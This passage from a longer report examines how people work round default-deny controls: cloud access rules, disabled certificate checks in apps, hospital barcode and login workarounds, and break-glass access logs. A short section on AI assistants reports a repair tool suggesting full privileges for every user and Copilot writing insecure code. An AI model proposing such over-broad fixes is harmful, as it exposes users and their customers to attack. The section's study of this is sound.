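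The 72 packages are 37% of the total, which is close to Xu and colleagues' 38.1% only by coincidence. Their figure is a share of repairs, while the 37% is a share of finished packages, whose authors may never have faced a false denial. A mistake in a public package can also spread further than one on a private server, because everyone who runs the package with its original settings inherits it.

### Questions about the cloud

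Administrators increasingly set access rules on rented cloud services, where one application may depend on several services that each need permission to use the others. For *Mapping the Cloud*, Hashmi, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 251,904 posts about cloud security and privacy from the programming site Stack Overflow, dated from 2008 to March 2024. They used software to group the posts by topic, then read 625 closely.

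Problems with logging in and access rules appeared in all seven kinds of work that the researchers identified, from building web applications to managing databases. Many of the questions began with a denied request. In one, someone had followed Amazon's example access policy but still could not open a storage area. The policy was correctly written but attached to the wrong role (the identity under which a program runs). The accepted answer explained this and did not change the policy's text. A forum can therefore also lead people to a narrow fix, where an impatient administrator might have made the storage area public.

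Some refusals recur even after a correct repair. One administrator wanted a firewall to admit traffic from a single website, but the website's network address changed frequently, and each change would require a new rule. The administrator was looking for a way to avoid this work without giving up the protection. Each new rule would use up a little more of the administrator's compliance budget, while a rule that admitted every address would never need updating.

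The study is better evidence of what confuses people than of how often they grant too much access. Hashmi and colleagues found that 38.1% of the posts had an accepted answer. They sorted these answers by approach, such as changing the code, using a different service or reading the official documentation, but this doesn't show how many were insecure. They also found that people copied examples without fully understanding them, and that official documentation often didn't fit the asker's situation. Better documentation might therefore reduce bad fixes as well as bad questions.

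### What a certificate check does

Bad fixes also circulate as code that people can paste into their own software. One well-studied example turns off certificate checking. TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts connections to websites and to the servers that phone apps use, but encryption achieves little if the machine at the other end belongs to an attacker. The browser or app therefore checks the server's certificate, a signed file that links the server's name to a cryptographic key, before sending anything private.

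The app first follows the signatures on the certificate. Another organisation may have vouched for the signer, but the chain has to end at an authority the device already trusts. The app also checks that the certificate names the server it meant to reach and is within its validity dates. The server has to prove that it holds the matching secret key. If any of these checks fails, the app should refuse to connect, so certificate checking is a default-deny control.

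Suppose an attacker runs the wi-fi in a café and a customer opens her banking app. The attacker's machine intercepts the connection and answers in the bank's place. It can copy the bank's certificate, which is public, but it doesn't have the bank's secret key. It can make a new certificate in the bank's name with its own key, but no trusted authority should sign it. A correctly written app therefore refuses to connect.

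An app that accepts any certificate sets up an encrypted connection with the attacker instead of the bank. The attacker reads the customer's password, opens a second connection to the bank, and relays the traffic between them, so the customer sees her balance as usual. The attacker can also alter the traffic, for example by changing the account number on a payment.

Omitting one part of the certificate check may be enough to let an attacker impersonate the server. If the app verifies the signatures but ignores the name, the attacker can present a genuine certificate for their own website. Ignoring only the dates is less serious, but it lets an attacker use an expired certificate whose private key has leaked.

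### A test server and a permanent fix

A developer usually runs into certificate errors long before an attacker causes one. Suppose she is writing an app and testing it against a server on her own computer. No certificate authority has vouched for that server, so she signs its certificate herself. The app cannot trace the certificate to an authority it trusts, so it refuses to connect. This is a false denial, because the server is the one she wants.

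The narrow fix is to make the test version of the app trust that one certificate, but she then has to find out how the platform stores trusted certificates and keep the test settings separate from the released ones. She can also make the error go away with a broader fix, replacing the check with a few lines of code, copied from a forum, that accept every certificate.

Nothing then reminds her to remove them. When she releases the app, it connects to a real server with a valid certificate, which her code accepts because it accepts every certificate. The app passes her tests and works for her customers, who bear most of the risk. SELinux in log-only mode records what it would have blocked, but her replacement code keeps no record of the certificates it should have refused.

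Sascha Fahl and colleagues interviewed developers of vulnerable apps for a study published in 2013. Some had turned off certificate checks to use self-signed certificates during testing, then forgotten to restore them. Others had copied code from a forum without realising that it disabled the checks.

### Searching apps for disabled checks

In 2012 Fahl's team searched the code of thousands of popular free Android apps and found that a minority contained code that could accept certificates it should have rejected. Finding such code doesn't prove that an app uses it, so they also attacked a smaller group of apps. They captured login details for banks, payment services and social networks. One antivirus app accepted false virus definitions, which they could use to make it treat harmless programs as malicious.

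In the same year, Martin Georgiev and colleagues found broken certificate checks in software other than browsers, including payment tools for online shops. Many of the programmers had not meant to disable the checks. For example, cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, fully checked the server's name only if a setting had the value 2. An Amazon payment library set it to "true", which cURL read as 1, so the programmer disabled the protection while trying to enable it. cURL's developers later changed how it handles that value.

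Counts of broken checks may therefore include mistakes as well as deliberate circumvention, because the source code can look the same whether a developer disabled the check to save time or misunderstood the setting. The two cases need different remedies, since a clearer setting would help a developer who misunderstood it but not necessarily one who wanted to save time.

In a 2017 study, Felix Fischer and colleagues collected security-related code snippets from Stack Overflow, judged which were insecure, and looked for matching code in a very large set of Android apps. Many apps contained a match, and most of those had at least one insecure snippet. The insecure snippets included code that accepts any certificate. A match doesn't prove that the developer copied from Stack Overflow, because the developer and the poster may both have taken the code from somewhere else. But the matches do show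 that insecure code of the kind found on forums reached released apps.

### Defaults, free certificates and warnings

Android's designers responded by making the narrow fix easier. Since 2016, developers have been able to use a settings file to list the certificates an app trusts and mark some of them as valid only in test versions. The released app ignores those entries, so forgetting to remove them does no harm. From 2018, Android also blocked unencrypted connections by default in apps written for its newer versions. Google told developers that its app store would reject some common forms of code that accepts any certificate.

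Marten Oltrogge and colleagues examined the results in 2021 and found that most apps with their own network settings had made security weaker than the default, often by permitting unencrypted connections again. They also found recent apps in the store with broken certificate checks, despite Google's rule.

The sample has the same bias as a forum, so the result doesn't show that the new defaults failed. A developer who is content with the default has no reason to write custom settings, and only a small minority of the apps had any. The rest kept whatever protection their version of Android provided. The result shows only that developers who change network settings mostly loosen them, as one would expect if the default is already strict.

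Shen cites 2014 work by Fahl and colleagues, which found that many website administrators deliberately used certificates that would fail the checks, because they had few affordable options and little help from tools. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began offering free certificates to the public in 2015, along with a way for software to obtain and renew them automatically. This removes the price and much of the work for public websites, but it doesn't help a developer whose test server exists only on her own laptop, so test settings that expire on release are still necessary.

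Warnings may help people who copy code without understanding it. In 2019, Fischer and colleagues tested a version of Stack Overflow that marked insecure code and linked to safer alternatives. Participants who used it wrote more secure code than those who used the ordinary site. The experiment covered encryption code and was too short to show whether developers would stop noticing the warnings after months, as the students in the app store experiment partly did. A link to a safer alternative should stay effective for longer than a warning alone, though, because it saves developers from searching for one.

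### Answers from AI assistants

Many people now ask chatbots these questions instead, which Hashmi and colleagues think partly explains why their data contain fewer posts from 2023 and 2024. They found no new types of problem in the later posts. They did not analyse the accepted answers from that period, because some might have come from chatbots.

Chatbots also learn from forum posts, including bad ones, and earlier software gives some reason to worry about this. Before building Multiview, Shen and colleagues reviewed tools that recommend repairs based on how people had solved similar problems. For one access-denied problem, such a tool suggested granting full privileges to every user in the system. That repair would have resolved the denial, so a tool that learns from successful repairs can't distinguish it from a good one unless someone has recorded what else each repair permitted.

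Hammond Pearce and colleagues reported in 2021 that GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, often wrote code with similar weaknesses when they gave it security-sensitive programs to complete. Their test is poor evidence of how often a current assistant would disable a certificate check, because today's assistants are far more capable and the test involved writing new code rather than fixing a refused connection.

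Over-broad fixes can also come from the person asking for help. Two developers in Alhindi and Hallett's Seccomp experiment wrote filters that permitted too much, and only one of them used ChatGPT. Both had already wrongly assumed that everything the program did was necessary.

An assistant might do better than a forum if it can inspect the system. In *Mapping Community Responses to Cloud Security Misconfigurations*, Hashmi suggests building assistants that take the administrator's configuration into account, and training them on accurate data so that they don't repeat errors. For the storage area that wouldn't open, such an assistant could check which role the program was using and propose attaching the policy to that role. It would still need information about who was supposed to have access, which the configuration may not record. Shen notes that even professionals struggle to keep an organisation's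 security goals clear as its systems change, sometimes because an earlier administrator left without documenting them.

A fair test would give several assistants the error from a self-signed certificate and count how many answers disable the check, how many trust only that certificate, and how many limit the change to the test version. It would also vary the request, because an assistant asked only to "make this error go away" has less reason to avoid disabling the check than one told that the app will handle payments.

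## Hospital workarounds to barcode checks and logins

Forum threads show what people did about a refusal, but rarely whether anyone was harmed as a result. In a hospital, a researcher can watch a nurse give out drugs, note the steps she skips, and compare what each patient receives with what the doctor ordered. This makes hospitals the best place to study circumvention at work, although the result is usually an error rather than an injury. Van der Veen (2018), in *Information technology and medication safety*, cites British research in which 0.6% to 21% of the administration errors that reached patients harmed them.

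### What the barcode check does

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, describe the usual procedure. The nurse works from a computer, often on a wheeled cart, that lists the drugs each patient is due. She scans her own badge to log in, collects the drugs, and checks their labels against the list. She then scans the barcodes on each drug and on the patient's wristband. The software compares both with the doctor's order to confirm that she has the right patient, drug, dose, route (by mouth or injection, for example) and time. If they match, she gives the drug and records it. If they don't, the computer shows a warning or sounds an alarm.

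After a warning, the nurse can fetch the right drug, find the right patient, or override the warning and give a reason. The check is default-deny in the sense that the software confirms no dose until the scans match an order. But the nurse already has the drug in her hand, and the software can't stop her from giving it.

Barcode checks can easily produce false denials. If the order is for 10 mg and the pharmacy sends a 20 mg tablet, the nurse is right to give half, but the tablet's barcode doesn't match the order, so she has to override the warning.

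A barcode match also doesn't prove that the nurse has the right patient, because the scan identifies the wristband and not the person wearing it. Lichtner and Dowding (2022), in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, therefore count asking the patient's name and date of birth as part of the check. They add that nurses have to deal with one patient at a time, or they may mix up the drugs after scanning them correctly.

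### Fifteen workarounds

Between 2003 and 2006, Koppel and colleagues studied a teaching hospital in the American Midwest and a group of four hospitals on the East Coast. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed 29, and attended staff meetings. They also took part in one hospital's formal analysis of what could go wrong and examined a month of override records. The nurses knew they were being observed, so they probably followed the procedure more closely than usual.

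The team found 15 types of workaround. Hospital researchers use "workaround" broadly, so the list includes skipped steps and overrides as well as ways to pass the scan without doing the check.

| Kind | What staff do | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Step left out | Scan a drug without reading its label or the medication list | Wrong drug, dose or route |
| Step left out | Fail to review the patient's current drugs (doctors) | Poor monitoring, wrong drug |
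| Step left out | Give a drug without reading the instructions for giving it | Wrong drug, dose, route or time |
| Step left out | Skip a second person's check of a high-risk drug, or treat it as a formality | Wrong drug, dose or route |
| Step left out | Give a drug without checking for new orders | Wrong drug, dose or route |
| Step left out | Give a drug without scanning the patient | Wrong patient |
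| Step left out | Give a drug without scanning it | Wrong drug, dose, route or time |
| Wrong order | Record a drug as given before the patient takes it | Missed drug |
| Step changed or added | Scan a copy of the patient's barcode | Wrong patient |
| Step changed or added | Carry scanned drugs for several patients at once | Wrong patient |
| Step changed or added | Scan the packaging after taking the drug out | Wrong drug, dose or route |
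| Step changed or added | Scan one package several times instead of scanning each | Wrong drug or dose |
| Step changed or added | Take the scanner into the room and leave the computer outside | Wrong patient |
| Step changed or added | Record a full dose after giving part of one | Wrong dose |
| Step changed or added | Turn off the alarm sound | Any of these errors |

Staff kept copies of patients' barcodes on carts, doorjambs, clipboards and the scanner itself. Some nurses wore several around a sleeve. A nurse with a copy can complete the computer record without going to the bedside, but if she scans the wrong copy, the software will confirm the wrong patient's drugs.

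The second person's check can become a formality even when the paperwork is perfect. Smith et al. report that when a nurse needs only part of a dose of certain sensitive drugs, a colleague must witness the disposal of the rest. In some hospitals, the colleague acts as witness when the nurse takes the drug out, before there is anything to dispose of.

### Why nurses work round the scanner

Koppel and colleagues identified 31 probable causes of the workarounds. Eleven concern the equipment. For example, after some batteries failed, staff kept the machines charging continually. This made the batteries wear out faster, and one hospital group had to replace every battery. Three concern the task, such as a scanning procedure slower than the alternatives. Two concern the patient, who may be asleep, agitated or under sterile drapes.

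Twelve causes are organisational, including short staffing, poor training and drugs that arrive without a barcode. In some cases, a label with a reminder to scan the barcode covered it. The last three causes come from the surroundings. For instance, insulin is kept in a refrigerator, so a nurse may have to carry it to the scanner, return the vial, and then walk to the patient.

Most workarounds have several causes. Koppel and colleagues linked giving a drug without scanning it to 19 of the 31 causes, so if a hospital fixes only its scanners, nurses will still have many reasons to skip the scan. Causes also combine. If a cart is too big for a patient's room, the nurse leaves it in the corridor and takes the scanner in. She then can't see a warning on the screen, and noise in the corridor may drown out the alarm.

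In December 2005, nurses at the four East Coast hospitals overrode the drug check for 10.3% of 307,698 recorded doses, giving the drug without a successful scan. They overrode the patient check on 4.2% of the 142,203 occasions when they gave someone one or more drugs. In about three-quarters of the drug overrides, the nurse reported only that the barcode wouldn't scan, not whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault. The most common reason for overriding the patient check was a missing or unreadable wristband.

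This suggests that most overrides followed false denials, but nurses supplied the reasons themselves. A nurse in a hurry could have reported a scanning failure that never happened. Only four overrides had a reason such as "no need to scan", but few nurses would want to enter that in a record their managers can read.

Some workarounds also don't appear in the records at all. If a nurse scans a copy of a patient's wristband on a doorjamb, the barcode matches, so the log shows a correct scan and no override.

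Even with these workarounds, the check caught mistakes. In the year from June 2006, nurses at the same four hospitals apparently switched to a different drug or patient in response to 23,828 warnings, about 65 a day.

### Errors with the check in place

Poon and colleagues measured the benefit in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010). They observed 14,041 drug administrations at an American teaching hospital before and after its wards began using barcodes with an electronic drug record. Errors other than giving drugs early or late fell from 11.5% of administrations to 6.8%. Errors that two clinicians judged potentially harmful fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. The new system also eliminated the mistakes staff had made in 6.1% of the orders they copied out by hand.

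The hospital did not assign wards at random, so other changes over the same period may have contributed to the fall in errors. The comparison is still useful because the nurses were doing their normal work, presumably with some workarounds. If so, the fall in errors reflects the benefit of barcoding with those workarounds included.

Van der Veen describes a review in which three studies found significantly fewer medication administration errors after hospitals introduced barcodes and one found significantly more. In the study that found more, most of the errors were wrong doses and wrong times, and the reasons included insufficient training and workarounds.

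Researchers have to record workarounds and errors for the same dose to find out whether the two go together. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) did this for 5,793 administrations to 1,230 patients in Dutch hospitals, in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*. The observers worked in four hospitals and disguised what they were studying, according to *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a follow-up based on the same data.

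Most administrations in these hospitals involved a workaround, 66% according to the first paper and 62.7% (3,633 of the 5,793) according to the follow-up. The most common workarounds were not scanning at all (36%) and not scanning patients because they had no wristband (28%).

The adjusted odds ratio for an error when the nurse used a workaround was 3.06 (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, so tripling the odds of an error less than triples its probability. For example, if 10% of doses given without a workaround involved an error, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 3.06 gives roughly 3 to 9, or an error in about 25% of doses, which is two and a half times the rate without a workaround.

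The association is strong, but it doesn't prove that the workarounds caused the errors. A nurse with too many patients may skip a scan and also make a mistake the scan would not have caught. The analysis adjusted for some differences between administrations but could not adjust for anything the observers didn't record.

The type of error is another reason for caution. Of the errors, 78% were omissions, in which a patient did not receive a drug that a doctor had ordered. Only 8% involved giving a drug that nobody had ordered, which is the kind of mistake a scan should catch. It is less obvious how skipping a scan would make a nurse leave out a drug. Sometimes the omission may even explain the missing scan, because a nurse cannot scan a drug that the pharmacy has not delivered.

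Time pressure probably explains part of the association. In the follow-up, the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high between 6 p.m. and 10 p.m. as on the morning round, and 1.6 times as high between 2 p.m. and 6 p.m. Thinner evening staffing might explain this pattern. Nurses gradually using up a compliance budget might also explain it, although a nurse on the evening round may have only just started her shift.

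### Attempts to increase scanning

Better evidence would come from a trial that removed the reasons for workarounds on randomly chosen wards, for example by replacing bad scanners and unreadable wristbands, and then counted both workarounds and errors. A search found no such trial. Koppel and colleagues say, without giving figures, that changes to software and hospital policies reduced several workarounds at their own hospitals.

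Recent studies describe many of the same obstacles. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of qualitative research, lists drugs and wristbands without working barcodes, inflexible or badly maintained systems, and distractions from colleagues and patients. The nurses in *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025) left the computer in the corridor, memorised which drugs to give, or worked from a printout of the electronic record. A printout is quick to consult, but it won't show if a doctor later cancels an order.

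Hospitals often respond with more training, but the effect may not last. In *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals* (2026), a study of barcoding in Britain's public health service, some clinicians didn't scan at the point of care or scanned items after using them, when a warning would come too late. Managers repeated the training, but one interviewee said that after a few months "it goes back to how it was". This looks like the drift towards easier practice that Rasmussen described. Ignorance doesn't easily explain it, since the staff had recently learned the procedure.

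People may be more likely to keep scanning when it saves them effort. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* (2026), pharmacists at a children's hospital said that scanning saved time when it replaced a manual check by a second colleague. They also valued scanners that read barcodes automatically and were easy to move between workstations. These opinions come from focus groups, which did not measure how often people scanned, but they fit the effort theories. Many nurses have to scan in addition to their other work, rather than in place of a slower check.

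### Shared logins and open sessions

A login is also a default-deny control, because the computer shows no patient records until someone proves who they are. Hospital staff share computers and move between them all day, so the time spent logging in adds up. As an invented example, a nurse who logged in 40 times a shift, at 30 seconds each time, would spend 20 minutes of the shift on logins.

Clinicians also leave computers logged in when they walk away, which lets anyone nearby read or alter a patient's record. Smith and colleagues describe a hospital that tried to prevent this by fitting its computer carts with proximity sensors that ended the session soon after the user moved away. But clinicians often have to leave the cart briefly to examine a patient, read a monitor or speak to a colleague, so they covered the sensors with polystyrene cups to stop the computer from detecting that they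 had left.

The hospital ended up less secure than before, because abandoned sessions that used to end after a set time could now stay open indefinitely. In a clear case of mismorphism, the configuration still required automatic logout, so the administrator would have had no reason to suspect a problem unless she went to look at the carts.

In a 2015 paper on access to hospital computers, Ross Koppel, Sean Smith, Jim Blythe and Vijay Kothari described other workarounds. Staff taped shared passwords to medical devices. Some teams had their most junior member keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard so that sessions didn't expire. Clinicians also left sessions open for the next person as a courtesy, and doctors had then ordered drugs for the wrong patient because the previous patient's record was still on the screen. Open sessions can therefore endanger patients as well as their privacy.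 The paper collects observed cases and doesn't measure how common they are.

In a survey of medical staff that Ayal Hassidim and colleagues published in 2017, most respondents had used a colleague's login. Trainees in particular often did so because they had no account, or because their own didn't let them do the work their seniors had given them. People in other industries borrow logins for the same reason. Smith and colleagues mention bank employees who routinely used a dead colleague's login because it had the right permissions.

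Staff who borrow logins to save time need a different remedy from staff who borrow them because their own accounts lack permission. Many hospitals now let staff log in by tapping a badge on a reader. George Gellert and colleagues measured this at a group of American hospitals in 2017 and found that it shortened logins. With a five-second login, the nurse in the invented example would spend about three minutes a shift logging in instead of 20, so she would have much less reason to leave a session open. But Gellert's team didn't measure whether staff shared logins less often. A faster login also doesn't help a trainee whose account lacks the permission she needs. She will still borrow someone else's login unless the hospital gives her the right access on her first day.

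### Violation or repair

Researchers disagree about whether a workaround is a violation of a safety rule or a way to compensate for bad design. The answer affects how a hospital should respond, because stricter supervision may stop violations but would also stop nurses from compensating for design faults.

Some workarounds plainly correct for faults in the controls. Smith and colleagues describe software that would not let a doctor leave a patient's record until he had ordered a blood thinner, because it had calculated a risk of clots. If the patient was already taking one, a second dose could kill her, so doctors placed the order to get out of the record and then went back to cancel it. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds, and question whether a nurse should wake a patient to scan his wristband before giving him a drug through a drip.

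But a workaround can be dangerous even when there is a good reason for it, because the person using it may not see how it can fail. In another of Smith and colleagues' cases, a doctor using a badly designed program couldn't find the right place to record a drug, so he entered it in a box where he expected others to notice it. The software didn't show that box to later users, so nobody saw the order, and the patient went into crisis.

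Lichtner and Dowding distinguish workarounds by whether the nurse still completes every part of the check. If a wristband has come off, she can ask the patient to confirm the name and date of birth on it, then scan it. This breaks the procedure but still confirms the patient, the record and the drug. If she instead picks the patient's name from a list on the screen and scans nothing, she loses part of the protection. Lichtner and Dowding call this kind of workaround "nullifying".

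Following the procedure does not always prevent errors. If a doctor enters an order in the wrong patient's record, every scan will match, the software will confirm the order, and a nurse who relies entirely on the scanner would give the drug. Lichtner and Dowding quote a nurse from an earlier study who sometimes saw an order appear that she knew "can't be for my patient".

This is a better test than asking whether the nurse obeyed the rule, but Lichtner and Dowding derived it by analysing the procedure and did not try it on observed cases, so it is unclear how many workarounds would pass. It also depends on the nurse's attention, and hospitals introduced scanners because attention fails. A nurse who checks loose wristbands carefully at first may only glance at them after a month.

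The evidence for the repair view is also partly circular. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (2013) is a review of earlier research. When the reviewers could not tell from a nurse's behaviour whether it was a workaround, they looked at the reason given for it. For example, they counted a failure to check a wristband as a workaround because a study had suggested that checking took too long. If researchers count a skipped check only when an obstacle explains it, they will find that obstacles explain workarounds. The reasons nurses give may also be justifications of the kind neutralisation theory describes.

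Even so, some obstacles exist whatever reasons staff give for their workarounds. A dead battery or a chewed wristband stops even a conscientious nurse from scanning, and disciplining her won't fix either. Koppel and colleagues conclude that following the procedure should almost always be easier than working round it, and that where it isn't, hospitals should coach staff instead of punishing them.

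Pressure to raise scan rates could make matters worse, because managers who look only at the rate will reward the more dangerous workaround. *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) describes a unit that wanted every nurse to scan both the patient and the drug at least 95% of the time. With such a target, a nurse who overrides the check because a wristband is unreadable lowers her rate, while one who scans a copy from her pocket raises hers. Smith and colleagues describe managers who misread a different figure. They saw more reports of mistimed drugs and concluded that care had deteriorated, when new software had only made such reports easier to file.

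## Break-glass access and what its logs show

Break-glass access, named after fire alarms behind a glass cover, lets users override a refusal under their own names. It is meant for emergencies, and the system records each use for later review. Without it, a trainee who lacks a permission may borrow a colleague's login, and the log then names the wrong person. Logs from Norwegian hospitals show that staff used such overrides mainly for ordinary work, and far too often for anyone to review every use.

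### How the design developed

Povey (1999) observed in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* that security systems rarely account for the risk of refusing access to someone who needs it. He described an "optimistic" access control system, which assumes that people have good reasons for what they do and lets administrators check afterwards and repair any damage. The system can restore the earlier version of a file that someone has wrongly changed, but it can't undo the disclosure when someone has wrongly read a secret.

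Hospitals mostly need to protect secrets, so they have to rely on holding people accountable for what they read. *How to break access control in a controlled manner* (Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2006) sets out a design for a hospital in Porto where more than 500 doctors used the electronic record every day. When a doctor requests a record she isn't authorised to see, the system tells her so and warns that it will record what she does. If she chooses a reason and confirms, it opens the record at once and notifies her superior. Ferreira and colleagues call this "maximum freedom" combined with "maximum responsibility". It was stricter than the old arrangement for paper records, which anyone who got into the records room could read unless a colleague noticed.

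Other organisations used emergency accounts, keeping the password of a powerful account in a sealed envelope or behind glass. Whoever opens the envelope gets all of that account's rights, even if she needs only one of them. Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, proposed overriding single permissions instead. Write p ⊑ q if policy q allows everything that policy p allows. An emergency policy e is then any policy for which

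regular policy ⊑ e, and e ≠ regular policy

so it never takes away a right that someone normally has. The software tries the regular policy first, then the emergency policies that are currently active, starting with those closest to the regular one, and applies the first that permits the request. In their example, only the owner of a medical record can normally read or change it, and the emergency policy lets every user read it but still not change it. Each policy can also carry obligations, such as writing a log entry or asking the user to confirm. If the software can't meet an obligation, it refuses access.

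All three designs apply some of the control after the action instead of before it. Hystad (2014) writes in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access to Norwegian hospital records, that the rule in most safety-critical systems is to deny access when in doubt, whereas in health care it is to allow it. Wrongly denying access could lead to a patient's death, which is worse than the partial loss of privacy that usually results from wrongly allowing it.

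Logging can also deter people from access their work requires. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian health workers in which 5.1% had at least once avoided reading something they should have read, because the system would log it. In a later survey of 264, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them in this way.

### How often staff use the override

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system and concluded that staff used its overrides too often and too widely to count as exceptions. Hystad gives figures for eight hospitals in central Norway from Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009). The record system had one override for emergencies and another for legitimate needs that the rules had not foreseen.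 In one month, staff used the general override 54,096 times, or 17% of all the times they opened a record, and the emergency override 67 times.

Hystad counted overrides himself at Sørlandet hospital, which used a different record system. Staff there made 33,577 overrides in August and September 2013, for the following reasons.

| Reason chosen | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
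| Enquiry from someone treating the patient | 6,733 | 20% |
| Finishing work after treatment | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for public bodies, lawyers or insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Other non-emergency reasons | 4,323 | 13% |
| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |

Most of this is office work. Secretaries averaged 19.9 overrides each over the two months, and senior doctors 7.6.

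The reasons users give for overrides are unreliable. At Rikshospitalet, an Oslo hospital where people used an override for about 15% of the documents they opened, a third of the heaviest users did not choose their reason deliberately. Of 17 frequent users interviewed there, about half found the override irritating and the rest said they had got used to it. Users become habituated to requests for a reason much as they do to warnings.

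The Porto hospital used its override more narrowly, to protect genetic test results. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2010) covers the override's first 15 weeks. The hospital had authorised 11 doctors to read these reports. Other doctors tried to open one 385 times. After seeing the warning, they went ahead 208 times (54%) and turned back 177 times. The authorised doctors made 86 attempts. If all of those attempts succeeded, 71% of the openings went through the override. Urgency was the most common reason, but some doctors said that they ought to be on the authorised list.

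Farinha and colleagues take the 177 retreats as evidence that the warning keeps unauthorised people out. Some of those doctors were probably curious. Others may have needed the report but not wanted to explain themselves, like the Norwegian staff who avoided leaving a trace in the log. They also report that unauthorised access fell from 17% of the number of stored reports in the previous year to 11%, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the second figure seems to include attempts that ended at the warning, and the number of reports had tripled. By the same figures, unauthorised doctors opened about 186 reports before the change and 208 after it.

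### Who reads the log

If a reviewer needed three minutes for each override, the 54,096 general overrides recorded in one month in central Norway would have taken about 2,700 hours to review, or the full-time work of 17 people. The 67 emergency overrides would have taken one person less than half a day. Three minutes is optimistic when the stated reason is vague. Rostad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to audit their log for misuse because it was so large and so many of the reasons were uninformative.

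*Fact sheet 14* explains that Norway's code of conduct for information security in health care requires hospitals to follow up every use of the emergency override as a nonconformity. Sørlandet could have done that for the 180 cases it had in two months. But an employee who wanted to snoop would have been safer using the general override and choosing "quality assurance", because that access would have been harder to spot among 10,031 others.

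Sampling reduces the work but rarely finds misuse. If one override in 1,000 is misuse, the 20,000 include 20 cases, and a random 1% sample catches one every five months on average. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong for months may well stop looking closely. Even a small sample can be too much work. In simulations described in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, checking a few percent of the entries at a large hospital was still a very large job. Before their own system was in full use, Ferreira and colleagues worried about what would happen if managers received so many notifications that they ignored them.

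Software can pick out some suspicious cases. In a pilot at two Oslo hospitals, a program scored about 7.3 million record openings by how far they departed from normal patterns. It gave 150 an especially high score, and 29 went to managers for follow-up. In two Norwegian surveys, 13.6% and 17.6% of staff admitted reading a record without a professional reason at least once. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the surveys cover longer periods and the pilot tested only eight patterns of misuse, but the program probably missed many improper openings.

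In Denmark, patients help check who has opened their health records, because they know which doctors they have seen. According to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, software compares each access with hospital admissions, payments to family doctors and referrals to specialists. If a doctor with no such link to a patient opens the patient's record, the patient gets a letter. Most patients never get one, so those who do have good reason to read it. A random sample is also checked twice a year. The authorities find a small number of abuses each year, a few of them serious enough to lead to a court sentence.

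### Frequent overrides as a sign of a wrong rule

Break-glass logs can help the people who write access rules, even when they are useless for catching snoopers. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons were a good starting point for working out what the ordinary rules should allow. Several of the needs that Rostad identified were predictable, such as handling a referral or seeing an outpatient. One arose because the hospital had registered a patient wrongly, so staff could not open the record of someone in their own ward.

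At Sørlandet, the five most common reasons accounted for 87% of the overrides. If ordinary rules had covered those five tasks, about 2,250 overrides a month would have been left, and one reviewer could have read them all. But the new rules would have to be narrow, because a rule that let anyone doing quality assurance read any record would also remove the protection. A better rule might open only the records that a particular review covers.

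Better rules may not be enough to prevent frequent overrides. In 2012, Sørlandet introduced decision-based access, which opens a patient's record to staff when someone decides on a step in her care, such as admitting her. In 2013, its staff still made nearly 17,000 overrides a month. There is no earlier count, so it is unclear whether the new system reduced the number.

The number of overrides is more trustworthy than the stated reasons, because staff can pick a false reason but can't easily open a record without adding to the count. Counts by occupation are particularly useful. Secretaries' heavy use suggests that the rules were designed around treating patients and didn't account for paperwork, which a hospital could learn without relying on the stated reasons. But a high count could also mean widespread snooping, so someone still has to ask the secretaries what they were doing.

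### The drug cabinet at Vanderbilt

Overrides on hospital drug cabinets are more dangerous than overrides on patient records. These automated cabinets normally release only drugs that a pharmacist has approved for the patient, but staff can override this in urgent cases. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to fetch the sedative Versed, which a doctor had ordered for a 75-year-old patient who was due to have a scan. The cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. Vaught typed the first two letters of the brand name, didn't find it, switched to the override and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The patient died. Vaught had missed further warnings, including one on the vial's cap, and the imaging department had no scanner for a barcode check.

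In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

One issue in the case was whether the override was routine. Vaught said that nurses used it every day, that the hospital had told them to use it to get round delays during a change of record system, and that this patient's care had involved at least 20 overrides in three days. A hospital medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the technical problems with the cabinets weeks before the death. Both had an interest in the answer, and neither claim is a count of overrides across the hospital. Both claims could also be true, because nurses who started using the override to avoid delays could easily have kept using it after the delays ended.

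The refusal that led to the override was a false denial, because the sedative was available to her without an override under a name she didn't search for. The override then gave her a far more dangerous choice of drugs than the approved list. The cabinet recorded what she took, but reviewing the record afterwards could not undo the injection. The override needed safeguards that worked beforehand, such as a second person's approval for drugs that paralyse. Safety groups have since urged manufacturers to make nurses type at least five letters of a drug's name.

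### Emergency accounts in the cloud

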